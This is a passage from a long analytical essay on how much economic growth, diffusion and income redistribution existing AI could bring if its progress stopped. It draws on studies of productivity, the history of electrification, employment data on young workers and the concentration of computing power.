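Some economists already see an effect. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, a summary of a talk, attributes half of the 2% annual growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the increase in that growth rate since 2012–2017, to software and research on software. But this counts all software, including payroll systems and phone apps, and ChatGPT was available for only about the last two years of the period, so the figures are better evidence for the effect of software in general than for that of language models.

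Spending on AI is easier to find in the data. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that this spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive. If progress stopped, companies might cancel some planned data centres they no longer needed for training, so GDP could fall at first.

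A productivity gain could also be hard to see. Jones observes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, antibiotics and computers did not raise that rate permanently. Those inventions may have kept it from falling as older ones ran out of new uses. AI could do the same, adding a percentage point a year while total growth stayed near 2%. Steady growth would therefore not prove that AI had missed the threshold, which compares output with what it would have been without AI.

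### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model of the American economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes its three cases, called modest, substantial and extreme. Jones is the Charles Jones who writes about weak links. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives the main figures.

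| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher |

None of the scenarios assumes that AI stops improving, but the modest one comes closest. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Anthropic's economists describing AI in this scenario as "a small technology" that makes changes "around the margins". The scenario's share of tasks is also about what Tamkin and McCrory's method would imply for 2030 if AI spread steadily over a decade and had spread less than halfway by then.

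The gains don't match, though. An extra 1.8 points of growth a year would add more than 7% to output per worker in four years, closer to the substantial scenario's 8.3%. In the modest scenario, each task that AI takes on adds much less. Trial results and problems with checking make this smaller gain easier to believe, at least for models used much as people used them in 2025.

A freeze could still lead to the substantial scenario if companies adopted existing agents very quickly. In that scenario, AI would do half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. The AI of late 2026 would have to be reliable enough for that much work, and employers would have to reorganise in only four years. Reorganising would be easier with more time.

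Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model counts only what the economy could supply. If many people lost their incomes and stopped spending, companies might have no reason to produce so much. This hardly matters in the modest scenario, where few people lose their jobs, but the larger projected GDP gains could be too optimistic. The size of those gains would then depend partly on how they were divided between workers and owners.

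### Forecasts that need better AI

Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The highest forecasts assume that AI keeps improving, so they are irrelevant to how much existing AI could add.

Some scenarios of very fast growth assume that technology keeps improving, so a freeze in AI progress rules them out. Korinek's earlier scenarios, for example, include growth of 18% a year, but they depend on AI gradually learning harder tasks until it can do essentially everything people do. In a scenario from Jones and Tonetti, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have and no weak links remain.

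Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth for ten years is more compatible with a freeze in AI progress. According to AI Frontiers, the bank expects companies to invest in AI, train their workers and develop complementary technologies, much as they did with electricity. The OECD expects barely 0.5 points because it thinks regulation, licensing and liability will slow adoption. The two could disagree about these factors even if AI never improved again.

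Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on science because he doubts that it will produce large advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The objection is stronger over twenty years, because a discovery that researchers made with an existing model could keep raising output long after every company had adopted the model.

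Some forecasts of explosive growth go further and treat AI agents as researchers that companies can copy without limit. The build-out version would allow the copying, but the agents still couldn't do some parts of research, and would have to wait for human researchers or physical experiments. A thousand copies of a frozen model might propose a new drug every day, but doctors would still have to test each drug in a clinical trial and wait to see whether the patients got better.

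## How long the spread of existing AI would take

Existing AI adds nothing to output until people use it. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion", which includes the reorganisation of work that its use requires. The second premise of the sufficiency hypothesis is that AI could diffuse without further progress. Some diffusion is almost certain, since companies already own tools that most of their staff barely use. It is much less clear whether this would take ten years or forty.

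### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Electricity's share of factory power was just over 50% two decades later, in 1919, and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

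Cost explains part of the delay. In the early 1890s, electricity was usually cheaper for workshops that needed little power, but large plants did better with large steam engines.

The layout of factories mattered more. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. The first factories to go electric usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found a single motor driving 1,200 looms this way. This system still wasted power on friction, and all the shafts had to turn even when few machines were in use.

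The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order in which materials moved, and alter one department without shutting down the others. Few did this before the 1920s, because it didn't pay to scrap a plant that still worked. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

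This history gives the sufficiency hypothesis some support. By late 1886, American cities had 250 electric motors of 0.5 to 15 horsepower, so motors small enough to drive a single machine existed more than thirty years before most factories made good use of them. Much of the later gain came from reorganising work around a known device.

But the technology also improved in the meantime. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, partly because utilities built larger and more efficient power stations and linked them in regional networks. If progress in electrical engineering had stopped in 1886, utilities could have built more stations of the old kind, but their power would have cost more and fewer factories would have bought it.

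Some of the causes had little to do with electricity, so a forecast based only on the technology would have missed them. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in the decade to the early 1920s. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to save labour, just as good conditions for investment let them build new plants.

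### Steam, computers and the countries that came later

Steam took even longer. Crafts's estimates spread its gains in Britain over a century and a half.

Computers spread faster. They supplied less than 2% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 18% in 1992, according to figures that David and Wright take from Jorgenson and Stiroh. But this measure rises when computers improve as well as when businesses use more of them, so it overstates how far the computers of 1979 would have spread without further improvement.

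David and Wright thought that by the late 1980s the American economy had computerised about as far as its factories had electrified by 1900. They warned against using this comparison to predict what would happen next, because a technology's spread depends on future business and policy decisions. The same warning applies to predicting that AI will take forty years to spread because electric motors did.

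Countries that adopt a technology late can move much faster than the pioneers. Britain created its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a well-developed system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If AI stopped improving, every company would be much like a follower, since the technology would stay the same while people worked out how to use it.

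Fast diffusion brought Britain smaller gains, though. Total factor productivity in its manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms benefited from managers used to high wages and from a large supply of high-school graduates who could keep learning new routines. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much a technology adds to output.

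### Why productivity can fall first

Companies have to invest in a new technology before they benefit from it, and much of this investment doesn't appear in economic statistics. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a day. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a day, and the company's measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those ten people are creating something valuable. The next year they return to production and the company makes 115 units a day. Its measured productivity rises by 28% from the year before, but the real improvement is 15% over the level before the redesign.

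*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that the same thing can happen in a whole economy. Official figures understate productivity growth while companies build up these unmeasured assets and overstate it when the assets start to pay off. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

After adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures indicated. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so it was evidently still widening decades after companies first bought computers. In the working paper they also looked at investment related to AI and found small but growing effects, though that was several years before ChatGPT.

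The J-curve makes weak productivity figures poor evidence against the sufficiency hypothesis, at least in the early years. They aren't evidence for it either, because a company that spends a year on a useless reorganisation looks the same at first as one that is about to become much more productive.

The upturn might come sooner if AI progress stopped. While models keep improving, companies have to keep redesigning work to suit them, so the hidden spending continues. If models stayed the same, companies could finish the redesign and move the people working on it back to production.

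### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The first three columns of this table follow Narayanan's slides for a talk with the same title, and the last column applies the stages to the build-out version of "no further progress".

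| Stage | Example | What slows it down | After a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same approaches | Ends |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making an able model reliable enough to use | Continues |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, and safety | Continues |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, laws and norms | Continues |

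If AI progress stopped, only the first stage would end. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, so effects will be gradual even if progress stays rapid. They cite air traffic control as an example of how slowly institutions can change, because it still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising.

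If they are right, a stop in AI progress would make little difference to how fast AI spreads. Their critics would answer that better AI lowers the barriers to adoption. An agent that could learn a job the way a new employee does, for example, might fit into a company with almost no reorganisation. But that reply doesn't apply to the sufficiency hypothesis, which assumes AI stops improving, so the case for slow diffusion is stronger for existing AI than for AI that keeps improving.

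Part of Narayanan's evidence is that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Assuming that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI, he estimates that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures are for an earlier generation of products than the agents of late 2026.

He also points to radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. This is good evidence that replacing a profession takes longer than matching its skills, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI spreads, since hospitals could use AI on every scan and still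 need radiologists for the rest of the job.

Some barriers are much easier to remove than others. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone used the reasoning models in ChatGPT until GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, nearly a year after the first reasoning models came out. Use then rose dramatically. Under the build-out version, developers could keep making changes like this one, which don't require users to learn anything. But changes to a product can't remove barriers such as a licensing law or the need to merge two departments.

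### How far AI has spread

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. Seventeen years after Edison started selling power, about one American home in 33 had electric light, whereas two in five American adults were using generative AI within a few years of ChatGPT's release. The comparison favors AI a little, because someone had to wire each house for electricity, while people could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned. Existing AI would keep that advantage if progress stopped.

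Those who expect fast diffusion also cite the revenue of AI companies, which has grown unusually quickly. Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, because people who pay for a tool presumably find it useful or expect to. But revenue includes spending on trials that customers later abandon.

The consulting firm McKinsey has one of the longer-running surveys of businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in May and early June.

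| Share of respondents reporting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use of AI in at least one part of the organisation | 88% | 89% |
| AI use in at least three parts | 51% | 56% |
| Scaling agents, in organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, in smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |
| Any contribution from AI to operating profit | About the same as in 2026 | 37% |

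An organisation counts as "scaling" agents if it has moved beyond experiments and pilot projects in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing. In each function, at most about 12% of all respondents said they were scaling agents, so most work in these organisations was still done without agents.

How far AI has spread depends on the measure. Diffusion is nearly complete if measured by the share of organisations that use AI at all, but it had barely begun if measured by the share of working hours in Narayanan's slides. The use of agents in large companies falls between the two and is growing fast. If the share of large companies using agents followed a standard S-shaped curve and kept up the pace of the ten months between the two surveys, it would go from 10% to 90% in six or seven years. The same calculation can't produce a timeline for smaller organisations, because their share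 didn't change between the surveys.

Two surveys are a weak basis for a trend, and both rely on people's own accounts of what their employers do. The flat profit figure should worry optimists more. Companies may still be in the dip of the J-curve, or competition may be forcing them to pass the benefit on to customers. The 80% of respondents who think AI has made them more productive may also be wrong, as the programmers in METR's first trial were.

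A lack of reorganisation seems to be limiting the gains from AI, as it did with electrification. McKinsey calls organisations "high performers" if they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Only 92 respondents were in the high-performing group, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

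People inside companies also tend to expect change too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

### What a stop would change

If AI progress stopped, companies would have one less good reason to delay adopting it. Suppose a company spends $1 million adapting its systems and training its staff to use a particular model, which saves it $400,000 a year. The company loses $600,000 if a better model makes that work obsolete after one year, but gains $1 million if the model stays the best available for five years. Zvi made this argument about adapting AI to individual jobs, and it applies at least as strongly to redesigning a whole department.

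Other people could also settle on how to use AI. Training courses would stay up to date, insurers could collect several years of claims involving the same model, and regulators could approve a system without worrying that its developer would replace it within months. Software companies could agree on common standards. All this would help most at Narayanan and Kapoor's last stage, where organisations, laws and norms have to change.

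On the other hand, some uses might never become practical. David and Wright cite a definition of general-purpose technologies that lists wide scope for improvement as the first of four characteristics. They also cite economic models in which particular industries can't adapt the technology until it improves, or in which adopters face risks that decline only as suppliers make it better and cheaper. AI that stopped improving would spread quickly through the work it suited and then stop spreading, so its S-curve of adoption might be steeper but level off lower than if progress had continued.

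Investment could fall too. Many investors are paying for future models, and they might withdraw if they learned that none were coming. A financial slump would leave other companies with less money to reorganise, whereas the favourable conditions of the 1920s helped American manufacturers build electrified plants. Sixty per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year, but they gave that answer while AI was still improving.

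### The cost of running AI

AI developers charge business customers by the token. The price of a token has fallen, but it is less clear whether AI has become cheaper to use. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that the number of tokens used has grown faster than the price has dropped, because agents and reasoning models generate so many. If the price of a token halves but an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a job, the job costs five times as much.

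People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about price depending on whether they look at tokens or finished tasks. Comparing work of the same quality removes part of the disagreement. An expensive agent may do something no earlier model could do at any price, so its price doesn't mean the old task has become more expensive. A company that only needs the old task can usually pay less for it than before.

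A stop in AI progress would end much of this fall in cost. 80,000 Hours' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the computing cost of running a model would fall by at least two-thirds a year. At that rate, Fable 5's full-budget cost of $950 for each accepted project on the Remote Labor Index would fall to about $317 after one year and $106 after two, well below the freelancers' $633. Without better algorithms or chips, the AI might remain more expensive than the freelancers indefinitely.

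Costs could still fall in other ways. Developers could run models on the chips they had used for training, so the price of computing might drop sharply at first. Chip factories could make existing designs more efficiently, and competition could reduce profit margins. Better harnesses can also help. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the better harness reduced the cost by 28%.

About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs already limited their organisation's use of AI. High performers reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as others, so cost seems to matter most to the organisations that have found the most uses for these agents.

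If AI progress stopped, existing AI would probably spread faster through ordinary office work, where a few cents of computing can save several minutes of an employee's time and the main obstacle is reorganisation. Agents that work for hours on a task and cost nearly as much as a person would probably spread more slowly. On present evidence, large companies might finish adopting existing AI in about ten years. Twenty or thirty years seems a more reasonable guess for a whole economy, which includes small firms, hospitals and public offices.

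### The same gain over ten, twenty or forty years

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, in which use grows slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again as the last adopters join. For the standard version, the logistic curve, a simple formula gives the greatest effect on annual growth:

peak extra growth ≈ 1.1 × full gain ÷ years taken to go from 10% to 90% use

The "full gain" is how much higher output would be if everyone who could benefit from existing AI used it. Suppose the full gain is 15%, between the low and high estimates of what existing AI could add.

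| Years from 10% to 90% use | Peak extra growth, points a year | Use twenty years after the 10% mark | Full gain needed to reach the 22% threshold by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | Nearly 100% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 90% | 24% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 50% | 44% |

If existing AI spread over ten years, growth in a country like the United States would nearly double for a short time. If it took forty years, AI would add so little in any one year that economists might disagree about whether it had any effect. Electric motors in American factories took about thirty years to go from a 10% share to a 90% share, based on a curve fitted to their shares in 1899 and 1919. At that speed, a full gain of 15% would add at most about 0.55 percentage points a year to growth. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of 1.8 extra points a year would shrink to about 0.6 if AI took thirty years to spread rather than the ten they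 assume.

As the last column shows, a full gain of 15% can't reach the threshold for radical change in wealth, however fast AI spreads. A gain of 25% could reach it if the spread took ten or twenty years, but would get only a little over halfway there if it took forty.

All these paths end with output 15% higher and growth back at its earlier rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues likewise expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but say its contribution to growth will depend on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level. They note that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically taken a long time.

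They also compare generative AI to the compound microscope, because it makes research more efficient. Discoveries researchers make with AI could extend the gains beyond the end of the S-curve.

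## Who would gain and lose income and wealth

Existing AI could raise output by 15% and still leave the average worker poorer. Average pay depends on both output and the labour share (workers' part of national income):

average pay = output per worker × labour share

If the labour share fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker rose by 15%, average pay would fall by about 4% and income from capital and land would rise by about 44%. A ten-point fall in the labour share within twenty years would count as a radical change in wealth, though a 15% rise in output would not.

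### How automation moves income to owners

Economists often explain such a fall with a theory from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this theory, the economy is a collection of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a company automates a task, the money it used to pay workers goes to whoever owns the machine, so the labour share falls. Automation also makes goods cheaper, and customers spend some of what they save on things that still need workers. Over time, companies come up with new tasks that people do better than machines, which pushes the labour share back up.

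Workers lose most from automation that barely saves money. Suppose they earn $60 of every $100 an economy produces, and AI takes over tasks for which they earned $10. If each task keeps its share of total spending, workers' share of income falls to 50%, however much money the AI saves. AI that does the tasks 10% more cheaply raises output by about 1%, so workers' total income falls by about 16%. AI that does them at a fifth of the old cost raises output by about 17%, so workers' total income falls by only about 2%.

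The effect of existing AI on incomes would depend on the job. AI saves a lot of money in routine office work, but agents that cost nearly as much as the people they replace would mostly transfer income from those people to the owners of chips and software.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that new tasks have already appeared throughout the Danish occupations most exposed to chatbots. Teachers, for instance, now use chatbots to detect homework that a chatbot wrote.

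Such work may come too late for people who lose their jobs to AI, because they may have to wait for companies that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses come before job creation. It uses American census records to trace how successive generations of new firms have added to employment since 1978, and finds that each generation keeps about 80% of the jobs it started with.

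If AI progress stopped, workers might keep new tasks for longer, because nobody could train a better model to take them over. This protection is weaker than it was with older machines such as looms, because a language model can often attempt a task invented after it was built, using written instructions.

### Fewer first jobs

If AI is already replacing paid work, young people seeking their first jobs should be among the first affected, because companies can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of American firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

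Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed occupations, not because more of them left. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

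The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is one. They tested how much of the gap other differences between occupations could explain:

| Differences taken into account | Gap between most and least exposed occupations, ages 22–25 |
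|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Chance could explain the last of these gaps. The effect of education is hard to interpret, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In that case, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI.

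The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a wider gap than national surveys do. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although by November 2022 the difference was back to about its starting level.

### The case for blaming remote work

Many jobs that AI could help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that this overlap has misled researchers. Junior employees need supervision and learn from colleagues, which is harder when nobody is in the office, so companies may prefer to hire experienced people.

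Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, each considered alone, predicted about the same decline in junior hiring. Moving from an occupation one standard deviation below average to one standard deviation above it (roughly from carpenters to financial analysts for remote work) reduced the junior share of new hires by about five percentage points by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

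Junior hiring also fell later at firms and in regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. These advertisements are more direct evidence of what companies did than exposure to remote work, which only estimates it.

This result and the payroll study's can both be right because they measure different outcomes, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found most of their gap. If a company halves its hiring at every level, it will soon employ fewer young people, but the junior share of its new hires will stay the same. The payroll data also runs to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's data stops in 2025. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

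The timing is also disputed. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of early-career workers dropped suddenly when ChatGPT was released, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. It attributes up to a quarter of early-career workers' relative fall in employment to interest-rate policy. Even a sudden drop in late 2022 would be weak evidence of automation, because hardly any company had yet reorganised its work around a chatbot.

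### Graduates, Danes and Norwegians

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment should have jumped in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the US government's monthly household survey. Because graduate unemployment rises every summer, they compared the June–August unemployment of people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education with the same months in earlier years.

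The unemployment rate for young US university graduates was 7.3%, within its range of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

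Unemployment can stay flat while graduates' prospects get worse. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in this survey, but is missing from the payroll data's count of young programmers. The survey also covers too few people to measure small groups precisely, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may have been the first year companies used AI widely enough for any effect on graduates to show, and warn that later graduates may fare worse if use keeps growing.

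Denmark has better data on who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also held for heavy users, for workplaces that had invested substantially and for early-career jobs.

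This is strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years, but it is of little use for judging the agents of 2026. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could also miss a loss that affected both groups, such as lower pay across a whole occupation.

Norway's records are more recent and cover all private-sector employment. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) finds that employment has grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed. If AI were already destroying office jobs on a large scale, the difference should be much bigger.

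None of these studies measures the labour share, but the payroll figures allow a rough estimate. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them started in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall and nobody found other work, the lost jobs would be about 1% of all jobs, and the labour share would fall by well under one percentage point.

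The loss could grow much larger over time. If companies that didn't hire these people at 23 never hired them later, then after twenty years the shortfall would extend to workers in their early forties. But companies would then run out of experienced staff, so they would have a strong reason to start training people again.

### Dafoe's natural oligopoly

The income that workers lost could go to a few AI companies or to millions of shareholders and customers. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe expected a few companies to win because extra customers cost little to supply and their data is valuable. Training also favors companies with many customers, since a developer pays for it once however many it has.

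Language models don't fit the part about cost very well, because an agent needs computing power for as long as it works, whereas a social network can add a user for next to nothing. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that AI computing capacity usually costs $10 to $15 million a year per megawatt of power. He made this and his other estimates before OpenAI released Astra, and the companies haven't confirmed them.

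The best developers can now charge far more than that. Dylan Patel said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt used to serve customers. He believed that the company had become profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might follow in the third. A year earlier, both had relied on investors to cover their losses.

The oligopoly may not last, despite its high prices. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download one of these open-weight models, run it on rented chips and sell access to it. Dylan Patel said it was "not that hard" to make money this way using Kimi, a Chinese model. With so many possible sellers, competition should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it. Anthropic can charge more only while customers think its models are worth the difference.

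That difference could shrink quickly. Dylan Patel thought leading Chinese developers were not far behind, as far as the public could tell, even though most had only 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power each. He expected Anthropic to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of the year.

The scale of training is also less of a barrier than it seems. He estimated that the main stage of training for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most about $500 million at his prices for computing. Developers spend much more on research, which uses about half of their computing power, because they have to discover which methods work. A rival that knew the methods could skip most of this research, but companies keep many of their methods secret.

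Customer data would also matter less if progress stopped, because without retraining, a popular model would improve no faster than an unpopular one. Developers could still use what they learn from customers to build a better harness, but rivals can often copy a harness by watching what it does.

### What a stop would do to the leaders

A rival that is six months behind can stay that far behind as long as AI keeps improving. If the best models stopped improving but others could still train with existing methods, as in the retraining version, the rival would catch up in about six months. Dylan Patel described a milder case, in which developers held back their best models for safety reasons and their revenue per megawatt stalled or could even fall, because competitors' models became good enough again.

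Under the strict version, rivals would also have to stop training new models, so the leading companies would keep their advantage until someone leaked or published the weights of an equally good model. A government that banned all new training could therefore protect the companies it meant to restrain.

If AI progress stopped, the leading developers might at first get richer. Suppose a developer rents 100 megawatts of computing capacity at $13 million per megawatt, uses 40 megawatts to serve customers and earns $35 million from each of those. It takes in $1.4 billion and pays $1.3 billion for computing, which leaves $100 million before salaries and other costs. If it no longer needed the other 60 megawatts for research and training, and could get out of the contracts for them, its computing bill would fall to $520 million and its profit before those other costs would rise to $880 million.

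Its shares could still lose most of their value. A simple formula for what a company is worth is:

value = annual profit ÷ (return investors want − expected growth in profit)

If investors want 10% a year and expect profit to grow by 7% a year indefinitely, they will pay about 33 times this year's profit. If they expect no growth, they will pay only ten times this year's profit, or 70% less. Investors in some chip companies already seem to doubt that today's profits will last. Dylan Patel said that memory chip makers were trading at only two or three times their annual earnings.

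Capital spending depends even more on expected growth. He expected spending on AI infrastructure to be a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue in 2027. If progress stopped, companies would probably cancel much of this spending. Lenders could lose too. Most data-centre builders borrow against a customer's promise to rent the capacity, and if the customer can't pay, the lender is left with a claim on a partly empty building.

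Once several companies had equally good models, more of the profit would go to owners of things those companies couldn't easily copy. Power plants and grid connections would stay valuable because the models would still need electricity. Software companies that already have millions of business customers could choose the cheapest model to put in their products. If models could still be retrained, employers with detailed records of how their staff work could sell them as training data. The staff would probably get no extra pay for helping to train their replacements.

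The effect on owners of chips is less clear. The price of computing would probably fall, because OpenAI and Anthropic could serve two and a half times as many customers if they stopped research and training, which use about 60% of their computing power by Dylan Patel's estimate. But without better designs, the chips that people already own would stay competitive until they wore out. Older chips now lose value quickly because the newest ones do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

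Users might gain the most. Dylan Patel thinks most of the value of AI has gone to them rather than to its developers. For example, he says Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes from Jane Street. If competition lowered the price of AI, users would keep even more of the value. But many of the biggest users are large companies, so their workers and customers would benefit only if those companies raised pay or cut prices.

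### Whether computing power would still concentrate wealth

Dylan Patel expects wealth to become far more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid other buyers. Each began 2026 with about two gigawatts of computing power, and he expected each to end the year with more than five. Together they took about 30% of the capacity added that year, and they had signed contracts for 40% to 50% of the capacity due to be added in 2027. If this continued, they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

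In the same conversation, Dwarkesh Patel also concludes that if each copy of a model can do the work of a person, whoever controls the chips controls most of the world's labour. He estimates that the number of AI workers at a leading developer grows about tenfold a year and could pass the number of people on Earth by the end of the decade.

Both arguments would be weaker if AI progress stopped. Much of that tenfold growth comes from better chips and algorithms, so the number of copies would grow only as fast as factories could make existing chips. The copies also couldn't do whole jobs as people do, a limit Dwarkesh Patel sees in present models. If rivals had equally good models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no advantage in bidding for more computing power.

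They would, however, keep the capacity they already controlled until their contracts ended. Much of it belongs to other large companies. According to Dylan Patel, SpaceX could charge Anthropic and Google $25 to $40 million per megawatt because it had built data centres before finding customers for them. He says Meta is also hoarding computing power. If models were equally good, the oligopoly Dafoe feared might consist of the few companies that could afford to build data centres on this scale, whether or not they had ever trained a leading model.

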